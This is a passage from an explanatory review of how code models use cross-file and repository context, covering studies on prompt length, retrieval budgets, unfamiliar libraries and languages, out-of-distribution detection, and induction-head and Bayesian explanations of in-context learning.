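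Hong and colleagues also built a version of 138 of the files that included much more of each repository, averaging 146,000 tokens and reaching 338,000. With everything in the prompt, the average share of tests passed rose by about one percentage point for both GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-Coder. For Devstral it fell by 16 points to 13.72%, mainly because 39% of the prompts exceeded its context window of 131,000 tokens and produced an error. As an agent, Devstral scored 33.74%.

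### Why accuracy can fall as prompts grow

Truncation lowers accuracy by removing useful code. Shrivastava and colleagues used this to explain why a shorter context window reduced the gains from their Codex prompts. Accuracy can also fall when all the useful code is in the prompt, because the model may handle long distances between tokens badly or irrelevant code may interfere with its predictions.

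Models fail most clearly when the prompt extends to positions that never appeared in training. OpenCoder's exact-match score, for example, fell to zero at 16,384 tokens. But accuracy can also fall within a model's supported length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found this by holding the relevant text fixed and adding filler.

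One of their tasks was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions. They put filler between the description and the final instruction to write the code. In the strictest version, a mask stopped the model from attending to the filler, so it had access to the same text as in the short prompt, but with a larger distance between the two parts. The table shows the percentage of functions that were correct.

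| Masked filler tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3 | 34.8 |
| 3,750 | 51.8 | 27.5 |
| 7,500 | 35.3 | 26.3 |
| 15,000 | 40.8 | 24.4 |
| 30,000 | 7.3 | 26.9 |

The masked tokens could not distract the models, and 30,000 tokens is well within the 128,000 that Llama supports. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier work that attributes this kind of failure to an uneven distribution of positions in training, where even a supported distance can be rare. The mask may have added to the loss, since ordinary training text has no long gaps that a model can't read. Llama lost 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens and 19.4 with 30,000 blank spaces.

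Larger models were more robust. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8, although Gemini lost 11 points with only 7,500 spaces. Length alone may have an even smaller effect on the models of late 2026, but we can't tell from these experiments.

Irrelevant code in the prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (2024), models had to use functions defined far above the cursor, and accuracy on the harder tasks fell steadily as the researchers added irrelevant functions. Accuracy also dropped sharply between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for StarCoder2-7B and a Mistral model. Both use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends directly only to a limited stretch of text before it. The researchers suspect that this caused the drop, which would make it similar to truncation even though the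 code is in the prompt.

Finding a piece of code in a long prompt is much easier than using it. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a test in which the model correctly copied a simple function from any position in up to 128,000 tokens of code. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) includes harder tasks. In one, models had to fix real bugs in Python projects, given the files that needed changing plus enough random files from the same repository to reach the desired prompt length. In another, they had to answer multiple-choice questions about a whole repository.

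| Prompt length in tokens | Bugs fixed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bugs fixed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Questions answered, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 29% | 23% | 75.2% |
| 64,000 | 19% | 25% | 71.1% |
| 128,000 | 15% | 22% | 71.7% |
| 256,000 | 3% | 24% | 67.7% |
| 512,000 | not tested | 12% | 68.1% |
| 1 million | not tested | 7% | 69.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse with each increase in prompt length, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady up to 256,000 tokens. Scores fell much less for answering questions than for fixing bugs, perhaps because a patch fails if any detail is wrong. However, each length has its own set of 100 bugs, and the longest prompts come from larger projects, whose bugs may be harder. If they are, the table overstates how much random files hurt performance.

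A long prompt may also hurt accuracy more when its content is unfamiliar to the model. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed relevant code at the start, middle or end of long prompts and asked questions about it. For the strongest models, accuracy on Java stayed fairly stable from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B answered about 60% of the Java questions correctly, but only 40% of those in COBOL, an old business language, when the relevant code was at the start.

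### How much selected code is enough

For ordinary completion, a few thousand tokens of cross-file code bring most of the benefit. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, varied the budget for retrieved code with five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters. Raising it from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens improved exact match on RepoEval by 0.7 to 4.2 points, depending on how they divided files into chunks. More than half of that gain came from the increase to 4,096 tokens. Choosing a different retriever changed the score by at most 1.1 points.

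Some of this levelling off is due to the experiment's limits. The retriever returned at most ten chunks, too few to fill the largest budget if the chunks were small, and the whole sequence could not exceed 8,192 tokens. Still, the extra chunks helped on average, even though they ranked lower than the ones already in the prompt.

The best context budget can be smaller for a specialized model. In *MHRC-Bench* (2026), which tests completion of chip-design code, a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached its highest exact match at 2,048 tokens in all four language groups. At 4,096 tokens, exact match for Verilog and SystemVerilog fell from 37.80% to 30.12%. Even the current file can contain more than a model needs. *Beyond More Context* (2025) cut the code before and after the gap down to the enclosing function or class, and completions improved in Python and Kotlin.

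Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting code for a larger task than completion, fixing issues in a repository. They used 300 recent issues from Python projects. Their system, CQ2-CARE, asks the model twice which files must change, includes the full text of files named in both answers, and adds short excerpts found by text search. For each issue, they gave the other methods about as many tokens as CQ2-CARE, on average 13,800 with GPT-5.6 and 27,100 with Claude Opus 5.

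| Code in the prompt | Issues fixed, GPT-5.6 | Issues fixed, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| BM25 chunks | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Code shortened by LongCodeZip | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Files chosen by the model, with excerpts | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Only the files changed in the real fix | 49.3% | 46.3% |

BM25 often missed the files that needed changing. LongCodeZip, which deletes the code it rates least useful, usually kept those files but altered their text, so more of the patches failed to apply, because a patch must exactly quote the lines it replaces. Code completion doesn't require quoting other files, which may be why Zhang and colleagues could delete function bodies without making completions much worse.

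The context in the last row averaged 12,200 tokens. Claude fixed about as many issues with this context as with more than twice as much, so the additional code did no measurable harm. GPT-5.6 did better with exactly the right files than with the files it selected itself, but its selection had left out about a fifth of the right ones. Those missing files, rather than distraction from irrelevant code, may explain the difference.

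Models may not need whole files. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct files for 70 issues that required changes in several files. With whole files, averaging 25,400 tokens, it fixed 19 issues. With prompts trimmed to little more than the functions and other sections that needed editing, averaging 6,900 tokens, it fixed 25. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trimmed prompts also revealed where to make the changes, so the result doesn't prove that shorter prompts are better. When Sam-Bodden repeated the run with identical trimmed prompts, the model fixed 23 issues, and 6 of the 70 outcomes changed.

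## Projects, libraries and languages the model has not seen

A model trained on many examples of a library's use can often call it correctly without seeing its code. For a library that was not in the training data, such as a company's private one, the prompt has to supply the names, the parameters and the way the pieces fit together. The important measurements are how much accuracy a model loses on unfamiliar code and how much of that loss adding relevant text to the prompt can recover.

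### Codex on JavaScript from different projects

In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023) tested Codex on JavaScript functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions with their descriptions. They grouped the functions into domains in three ways: by the organisation that owns the code, by project and by folder. For testing, they kept only domains that had at least 96 functions and did not occur in the collection's training portion, which left 8 organisations, 15 projects and 10 folders.

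Codex had to write a function from its description. The prompt contained either only an instruction or up to eight solved examples, from the same domain as the target or from other domains. The scores are in CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the original code.

| Examples in the prompt | Split by folder | Split by project | Split by organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.49 | 5.72 | 5.77 |
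| From other domains | 16.82 | 17.47 | 16.82 |
| From the same domain | 25.73 | 24.64 | 23.87 |

Examples from unrelated code tripled the score, and examples from the same domain added another 7 to 9 points. Much of the first gain probably came from showing Codex what the task was, since OpenAI had trained it to continue code and a short instruction like "Write code:" doesn't name the language. The further gain must come from what functions in the same domain share, such as names, helper functions and style.

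Arakelyan and colleagues use Codex's score with same-domain examples to estimate how well it would do if the domain were familiar, and they conclude that models struggle on new domains. But a project's own functions would be useful in the prompt even if the model had trained on that project. The gap of 7 to 9 points is therefore a better measure of how much relevant examples help than of how much unfamiliarity lowers the score.

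Codex may well have also seen the projects during training. CodeSearchNet dates from 2019 and consists of code from GitHub, where Codex's training data also came from. Arakelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an overlap.

Similar functions from other projects worked about as well as functions from the same domain. When the prompt contained the eight most similar examples from the training portion, Codex scored about 26 on the split by folder. But some of these examples were near-copies of the target, so copying may explain part of that score.

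CodeBLEU can disagree with human judgement. Three other similarity measures ranked the three kinds of prompt in the same order, but none of them involves running the code. The task differs from repository-level completion because Codex wrote whole functions from descriptions, with no surrounding file. CodeT5, a smaller open model fine-tuned on the examples, gained only 1 to 4 points from same-domain examples, even with 32 of them.

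### Finding code that a model has not seen

The same doubt applies to RepoEval, RepoBench and CrossCodeEval when researchers use them to test newer models. Some overlap is certain where the training data is open. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found 3.6% to 20.8% of the reference solutions in common coding tests almost word for word in public training corpora.

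Researchers can also apply a date split like CrossCodeEval's to whole libraries. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose the Python library TorchData because it came out after October 2021, when the CodeGen models' training data ends. They found no code on GitHub that used it.

By 2026 TorchData was no longer new enough, so *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the two Zhang teams mentioned earlier) used two libraries first released in 2024 instead. It tested only models from 2024 or earlier, which had probably not trained on those libraries. A date split therefore tends to leave the newest models untested.

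The model can't have seen a file that is newer than its training data, but the file may still consist mostly of calls to libraries that have been public for decades.

Code that has never been public is safer for testing a model on unseen code. Researchers can use a company's private code, although others then can't repeat the test, or they can write new code themselves. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote the test programs for *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* from scratch and control their release so that future models are less likely to train on them.

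The surest way to know what a model has not seen is to train it oneself. In *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 110 million parameters on more than 9 million Java methods, after setting aside methods that used any of 50 chosen interfaces from areas such as security and Android programming. When the model then had to write calls to these interfaces, its BLEU score was up to 75% lower than on familiar ones. The prompts contained only the code above the call in the same method, so this result applies when nothing in the prompt explains the unfamiliar interface. The drop would probably be smaller for a larger model.

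### Private libraries

Zan and colleagues tested Codex on unfamiliar names by renaming a library it knew. They took 101 problems for Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, and changed the library's names, so that `pandas` became `monkey`, `dataframe` became `knowledgeframe` and the function `isin` became `iscontain`. Codex's success rate on a single attempt fell from 18.88% to 1.47%. The problems were otherwise the same, so the drop comes from the new names. A renamed copy of a famous library may be harder than a new one, though, because everything else about it suggests the old names.

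Descriptions of the library's functions were then put above the unfinished code, each giving a function's name, parameters and the first sentence of its documentation. BeatNum is a renamed version of NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The table shows the share of Codex's programs that passed their tests.

| Library | No descriptions | Two retrieved descriptions | Exactly the functions needed |
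|---|---|---|---|
| TorchData (50 problems) | 7.16% | 17.98% | 25.03% |
| Monkey (101 problems) | 1.47% | 1.92% | 3.58% |
| BeatNum (101 problems) | 6.95% | 9.54% | 8.59% |

The descriptions more than tripled the success rate on TorchData but recovered little of the performance Codex had lost on the renamed Pandas. One reason may be that the TorchData problems are easier, since Zan and colleagues adapted them from usage examples in the documentation and most need only one function. For BeatNum, they found that the main obstacle was numerical expressions such as `a[:, None]+b*2`, which function descriptions don't explain.

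They also trained CodeGen-350M on public Python files with such descriptions inserted before the code that uses them. Without descriptions in the prompt, the trained model scored 7.19% on TorchData, close to the original model's 6.72%. With the right descriptions, it scored 20.23%, compared with 9.84% for the original. The training evidently taught this small model to use descriptions, and the benefit was much larger than OpenCoder got from training on project files at ordinary prompt lengths. However, the test has only fifty problems, and each score is the best from several temperature settings.

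Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the two newer libraries, `ndonnx` and `numba-cuda`. Their 356 problems require an average of about five to seven library functions each. The prompts contained either no documentation or the full specification of every function needed.

| Model | numba-cuda, no documentation | numba-cuda, with specifications | ndonnx, no documentation | ndonnx, with specifications |
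|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13% | 13.10% | 15.86% | 30.36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.59% | 17.97% | 20.36% | 38.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.88% | 44.22% | 27.99% | 48.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.95% | 39.04% | 27.22% | 37.87% |

Zhang and colleagues stress, even in their title, that these gains are small. That is fair for `numba-cuda`, where the specifications added 5 to 9 points, but for `ndonnx` they added 11 to 21 points, nearly doubling the scores of the two small models. Some of the successes without documentation are programs that do the task without using the library. `numba-cuda` is also less new than its release date suggests, because it continues part of the older Numba project.

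Most problems remained unsolved even with perfect documentation. In one, `multiply` needed at least one array of the library's own type, according to the specification, and the prompt also described `asarray`, which creates such an array. DeepSeek-Coder called `multiply` on the raw input anyway, and the program crashed. The specifications contained signatures and explanations, while chunks from a real repository would often show a function in use.

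To teach a model such a library, Zhang and colleagues had it write practice problems and solutions from the documentation, discarded those that failed automatic checks, and fine-tuned it on the rest. This raised the success rates of three small models by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points compared with the same models given neither this training nor the documentation.

### Libraries that change after training

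A library the model knows can become partly unfamiliar when a new version adds functions or changes their parameters. Many projects stay on an old version for years. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested how well models distinguish between library versions. They traced every public function of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through a total of 29 versions and built about 124,000 questions. In some, the model fills in a missing call in real code; in others, it gives a function's name or full signature. Functions count as stable if their signature never changed across these versions, and as evolving if developers added, removed or modified them.

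| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

These are average scores out of 100 for models that had no documentation and did not reason before answering. The gap ranges from 6 to 11 points and is much smaller than the losses on private libraries, as one would expect if most of a library stays the same between versions. It widens towards the newest versions. Letting three of the models reason at length raised their scores but did not stop the gap from widening. Cipollone and colleagues found that training cut-off dates don't explain the pattern. A possible cause is that less public code uses the newest functions, so the training data contains fewer examples of them.

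Naming the library version in the prompt hardly changed accuracy. The models gave different answers, but apparently had not learned enough about the version to make them more accurate. Adding a description of the missing function, without its name, raised accuracy on calls by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation helps. The description may also help simply by showing which function the programmer wanted, since the surrounding code often leaves this unclear.

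The calls in this benchmark come from public repositories, which the models may have trained on. Cipollone and colleagues argue that memorized answers would keep accuracy steady across versions, but they found that accuracy declined. Memorization is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though it could still have raised the scores for older versions.

LibEvoBench compares names and parameters without running the code. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) does run the code. Each of its problems specifies an exact library version and comes with hidden tests and documentation for that version. The VersionExec test in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) also runs the code. Its developers had GPT-5.4 attempt each task without context and removed tasks where the model's solution worked under both the old and the new version. Like CrossCodeEval's filter, this filter exaggerates the relative benefit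 of added context for the model that did the filtering.

### Hazel, a language with little public code

Hazel is a research language from the University of Michigan that resembles OCaml and Elm. There is so little public Hazel code that GPT-4, when asked to write Hazel, often used syntax and library functions from similar languages. Blinn and colleagues used Hazel to test which facts about a program a model needs.

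They wrote five small web applications, including a room-booking system and a paint program that stamps emoji on a grid. In each, the model had to write the central function `update`, which takes the application's current state and a user's action and returns the new state. Its header is `update: (Model, Action) -> Model`, but `Model` and `Action` are defined elsewhere in the project.

Hazel's language server, the program that analyses code for the editor, can find them. The system works as follows:

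1. The language server determines what type of expression belongs at the cursor.
2. It looks up the definitions of the types in that expression, then the types those definitions mention, and so on.
3. It collects the headers of existing functions that produce any of these types, such as `clearGrid: Grid -> Grid`.
4. The model receives this information with a short lesson in Hazel's syntax and writes the function.
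5. The language server checks the result and returns any error messages, and the model gets up to two chances to correct its code.

Blinn and colleagues switched these components on and off and ran each combination 20 times per application. They repeated the experiment in TypeScript, a widely used language whose syntax does not need to be explained to the model. The table shows the average percentage of tests that GPT-4's code passed.

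| Context from the program | Hazel | Hazel, with error messages | TypeScript | TypeScript, with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function headers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Type definitions | 12 | 34 | 53 | 63 |
| Type definitions and headers | 48 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
| Six chunks found by embedding | 10 | 18 | 15 | 23 |
| All of the application's other code | 54 | 79 | 70 | 76 |

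Without context, GPT-4 scored zero in both languages, so its failure has little to do with Hazel being rare. It could not have learned from training that the paint program's actions have names like `StampEmoji` and `FillRow`, so it invented plausible ones such as `Paint` and `Clear`.

With types and headers in the prompt, GPT-4's test pass rate was 25 points lower in Hazel, the unfamiliar language, than in TypeScript. Error messages reduced the difference to 4 points, which suggests that much of it came from syntax errors that the model could fix once they were reported. The comparison is rough because it uses five programs and Blinn and colleagues selected the TypeScript headers by hand.

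StarCoder2-15B, an open model that received no error messages, did worse but showed a similar pattern in Hazel. It passed 1% of the tests without context, 15% with type definitions and 23% with both type definitions and headers. In two of the five applications, adding the headers lowered its score because it tended to use functions that had the right type but did the wrong thing.

Retrieval by embedding did poorly partly because it kept returning a misleading chunk. Blinn and colleagues had combined all five applications into one codebase for this test, and the chunk came from the to-do list application, which also has types called `Model` and `Action`. GPT-4 then sometimes wrote a to-do list. The chunks were only 150 characters long, so a better-tuned retriever might have done well. But a language server avoids this kind of error because it can determine which `Model` a name refers to.

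GPT-4 is an old model by now, but in the Pharo experiment newer models also benefited from relevant code in the project.

### Telling familiar code from unfamiliar code

If added code helps mainly with unfamiliar content, it should do little for tasks a model already knows. Maveli and colleagues tested this with 77 textbook algorithms, such as finding the shortest path in a network, in seven programming languages. Thirteen open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters solved an average of 41.2% of the 599 problems without added code, and 40.9% when the prompt included an implementation found on GitHub. On the 219 problems with a success rate below 25%, the added code raised the average from 12.9% to 16.9%.

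This fits the idea that context helps where a model has little knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Any change to a prompt changes some answers, and when models fail most of the problems, far more answers can change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Also, according to the appendix, the search found no implementation for 168 of the problems, while according to the main text every problem had one.

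One also cannot tell from a correct program whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Maveli and colleagues compared solutions from different models and found no two identical, though about 80% of the pairs they analysed used the same approach. They think the models recalled the algorithm without reciting stored text, but concede that output alone is not enough to confirm this. A good score on public code is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on private code.

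A program that recognises unfamiliar code could at least warn the user. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) presents two such detectors for code paired with comments. COOD learns from ordinary pairs to represent a comment and its code by similar vectors, and flags pairs whose vectors differ too much. COOD+ adds a classifier trained on unusual pairs, equal in number to about 1% of the ordinary ones.

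The detector COOD was moderately good at detecting three of four kinds of unusual pairs of code and comments, and COOD+ detected all four. The four kinds were pairs from Stack Overflow instead of GitHub, comments attached to the wrong code, comments with broken grammar, and buggy code. When such pairs made up 15% of a code search test set, a search model's score fell by about 5%. Filtering the test set with the detectors removed the loss.

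That filter raised the score by dropping difficult cases, but a completion tool can't drop a programmer's request. It could drop flagged chunks from the prompt. However, wrongly paired comments and buggy code are closer to misleading context than to unfamiliar content, and a single detector for both would treat them alike. The detector might well flag code from a private library, even though information of that kind brought the largest gains in the TorchData and Hazel experiments.

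## Why unfamiliar arrangements can still work

Codex and OpenCoder both made good use of cross-file prompts, although neither was trained on prompts built that way. There are three plausible explanations. The model may find an earlier passage that matches the code at the cursor and copy what came next. It may infer from the prompt what kind of project it is continuing. Or the prompts may be less unfamiliar than they look, because ordinary files already contain a similar mixture of pieces. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which prompts will help.

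Most research on these mechanisms used text models, so applying it to code completion involves some guesswork. The main exception is *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which examined the internal workings of code models. This team is separate from the Zhang teams mentioned earlier.

### Copying an earlier passage

A transformer has many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the prompt, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer.

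Suppose a retriever puts some text strings and a line from another test above the current file:

```python
"file not found", ", value = "
slug = CaseConverter().camel_to_snake(title)
def test_name(name):
    result = CaseConverter().
```

The right continuation is `camel_to_snake(name)`. If the tokens include `().`, `camel`, `_to` and `_snake`, copying works like this:

1. The early head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for `camel` in the second line now records that `().` came before it.
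2. The prompt ends in `().`, so the induction head looks for tokens with `().` recorded as their predecessor, and finds `camel`.
3. It raises the probability of `camel`, and the model writes it.
4. The same kind of match leads from `camel` to `_to`, then to `_snake` and the opening bracket.
5. After the bracket, the head favours `title`, which is wrong here. The model needs other information to write `name`.

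This copying doesn't depend on the strings at the top. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the rule works whatever A and B are, so it can work on unfamiliar input if the earlier text is a good guide to the later text. Copying should therefore still work in a jumbled prompt as long as short sequences stay intact. This fits the Long Code Arena experiment, where most of the benefit remained after half the lines were removed, since the remaining lines were whole.

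In a real prompt, `().` would occur many times with different continuations, so the match has to include earlier tokens such as `CaseConverter`. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this problem with synthetic sequences. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers switched off the induction heads in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but changed little when they switched off the same number of other heads. A model may also copy a name as a unit, since *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some heads in text models copy single tokens and others copy whole words.

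Codex also gained from lists of bare identifiers, where nothing like `CaseConverter().` precedes the method name. A simpler effect might explain this. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that five text models gave a higher probability to any token that had already appeared in the prompt, even a single random word. The probability usually started tiny but could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. If a list contained `camel_to_snake`, this effect could make `camel` more likely, and induction heads could supply the rest. They also found that irrelevant words slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in four of the five models, which would fit the small average loss that random code caused for Codex.

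A model that learns to copy can also copy content that was absent from training. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. The model first learned only which tokens were common, then abruptly learned to copy. It could also copy 25-token segments with a different mix of tokens than in training. A one-layer transformer never learned to copy, and the two-layer model failed to learn the copying rule when the training data had fewer than about 740 different segments.

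Song and colleagues removed 50 induction heads from each of several large text models. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary versions of two language tasks, but fell sharply when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or labels. Models may therefore depend most on copying from context when their training is little help, as with the names in a private library.

A model can still fail to copy what it needs from its context. *aiXcoder-7B-v2* (2025) describes a model that had about 16,000 tokens of context, including the project's own hashing function `_hash_naive`, but failed to call the function. How well a model retrieves from a long prompt may depend on a small share of its attention heads. In *HeadMem* (2026), masking the 64 of Llama's 1,024 heads that best matched the question's tokens cut the score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 7.1, while masking 64 random heads left a median score of 48.2.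 As a group, the heads that *HeadMem* selects in Llama behave like induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning everything a model picks up from its prompt. Their evidence for large models was only correlational, and later work contradicts part of the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 text models on tasks demonstrated by ten solved examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task itself. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads did no more harm than removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more when the measure was how much easier text becomes to predict as the context grows, which is arguably closer to code completion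 with project context.

### Inferring what kind of project it is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from prompts such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although an ordinary biography would not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi. In their account, the model treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden *concept* behind the text, such as the type of document. In code, the concept could be a project or an author with particular habits. For a prompt $x$, a completion $y$ and possible concepts $c$, the formula is

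$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\,P(c).$$

The model's prediction is thus an average over the concepts, weighted by how well each one explains the prompt.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an author either starts method names with a verb, as in `convert_camel_to_snake`, or leaves the verb out. From the current file alone, the model gives the first habit a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. It gives the name `camel_to_snake` a probability of 0.05 if the author uses verbs and 0.60 if the author doesn't. The overall probability of `camel_to_snake` is then $0.7 \cdot 0.05 + 0.3 \cdot 0.60 = 0.215$.

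A retriever now adds two methods from another class, `snake_to_kebab` and `kebab_to_title`. Suppose each name without a verb has a probability of 0.1 if the author uses verbs and 0.8 if not. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{no verb} \mid x) = \frac{0.3 \cdot 0.8^2}{0.3 \cdot 0.8^2 + 0.7 \cdot 0.1^2} = 0.965.$$

The probability of `camel_to_snake` rises to 58%, even though the name isn't in the prompt. Copying alone could not produce this.

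The formula also shows why an odd arrangement can be harmless. Suppose only one file in a million contains the jump from the retrieved methods to the current file. If the jump is equally rare for both kinds of author, the one-in-a-million factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. If it is five times as common among authors who use verbs, the probability of "no verb" drops to 0.85 and that of `camel_to_snake` to about 52%. In this example, the arrangement does harm only when it is evidence for the wrong kind of author.

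Xie and colleagues prove a general version for prompts with many examples. The model settles on the right concept $\theta^*$ if, for every other concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

The left side adds up how differently the two concepts predict each of an example's $k$ tokens. The right side bounds the error from the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples provide more evidence per join, so by this reasoning a prompt with a few long chunks should be safer than one with many short fragments.

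The proof covers only text from hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process. Small transformers trained on such text learned from examples in the prompt despite the joins between them, but failed if the prompt came from a concept absent from training. Reordering the examples also changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops the Bayesian account for large language models.

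Applied to code, the account therefore predicts that models will tolerate unfamiliar arrangements but have trouble with unfamiliar content. Models did have trouble with private libraries, but descriptions of the functions still helped, so models must also be able to pick up new facts. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that general operations such as copying could allow this.

### Familiar pieces in ordinary files

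An ordinary source file may begin with imports, list dozens of constants and contain a block pasted from somewhere else. Such files give a model practice in reusing names across abrupt changes of subject. Researchers exploited this repetition long before Codex. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) describes a cache model, which predicts the next token $t$ from the tokens $h$ before it:

$$P(t \mid h, \text{cache}) = \lambda\,P_{\text{ngram}}(t \mid h) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{cache}}(t \mid h).$$

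Here $P_{\text{ngram}}$ comes from counts of short token sequences in a large collection of code, $P_{\text{cache}}$ comes from counts in nearby code, and the weight $\lambda$ balances the two. According to *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018), the cache captures local repetition that the general counts miss. Files from the same repository or folder also tend to resemble each other, and *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models* (2021) uses this similarity to improve predictions.

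A cache model only counts short sequences, so shuffling pieces of the cached code changes the counts only where the pieces join. A transformer is far more sensitive to order, but it trains on the same repetitive files.

An experiment on English text shows that such repetition in training can matter a lot. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. The models' accuracy at learning from examples in a prompt fell by 51% in relative terms, compared with 2% when the team replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart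 on average, so the models learned to use fairly distant text. The effect persisted when the team excluded simple repetitions, which suggests that the models learned more than literal copying from these pairs.

Overlap with ordinary files explains how a model could have learned to copy or infer, so it is compatible with the other two explanations. If this explanation is right, a prompt should work less well the less it resembles a file.

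### Comparing the explanations with completion results

| Result | Copying | Inference | Overlap with ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code adds little | Fits, since it has few useful matches | Fits if the current file already reveals the project's habits | Explains the lack of harm, but not the lack of benefit |
| Models follow outdated signatures | Fits | Fits | Fits, since old code looks ordinary |
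| Relevant files help more near the cursor | Not predicted by the basic mechanism | Not predicted by the formula | Fits, since nearby code in a file is often the most relevant |
| Half the lines can be missing | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

The OpenCoder experiments give some reason to doubt that the gains come mainly from inference about the project. Sapronov and Glukhov tested several copies of the model, each on the kind of context it had trained on, always with up to 16,384 tokens. For lines that use the project's own code, the table compares each copy's exact-match score with that context to its score with the current file alone.

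| Context from the project | Current file only | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Least relevant Python files | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| Comments and documentation | 26.1% | 26.9% |
| Function and class declarations | 25.9% | 28.2% |
| Random Python files | 25.9% | 31.9% |
| Nearby Python files, nearest last | 26.2% | 48.8% |

The least relevant files from the project added only 0.9 points, which suggests that the model didn't mainly need to recognise the project. If it had, almost any of the project's files should have helped. Random files added 6 points, but some of them were probably relevant by chance.

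Declarations contain function names but no examples of their use, and they added only 2.3 points, which suggests that the model needed lines to imitate. But in the Hierarchical Context Pruning tests on CrossCodeEval, deleting function bodies reduced performance only slightly, possibly because CrossCodeEval excludes targets that appear word for word in another file, which makes examples to copy less useful.

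Tests with outdated function signatures can't distinguish between the explanations. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, the prompt told the models to use the retrieved code as "available project evidence", so they may have been following instructions. The models also knew little about most of the functions, so they may have had little knowledge that conflicted with the retrieved code. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five text models followed the context 94% to 100% of the time when nothing in the prompt activated competing knowledge from training.

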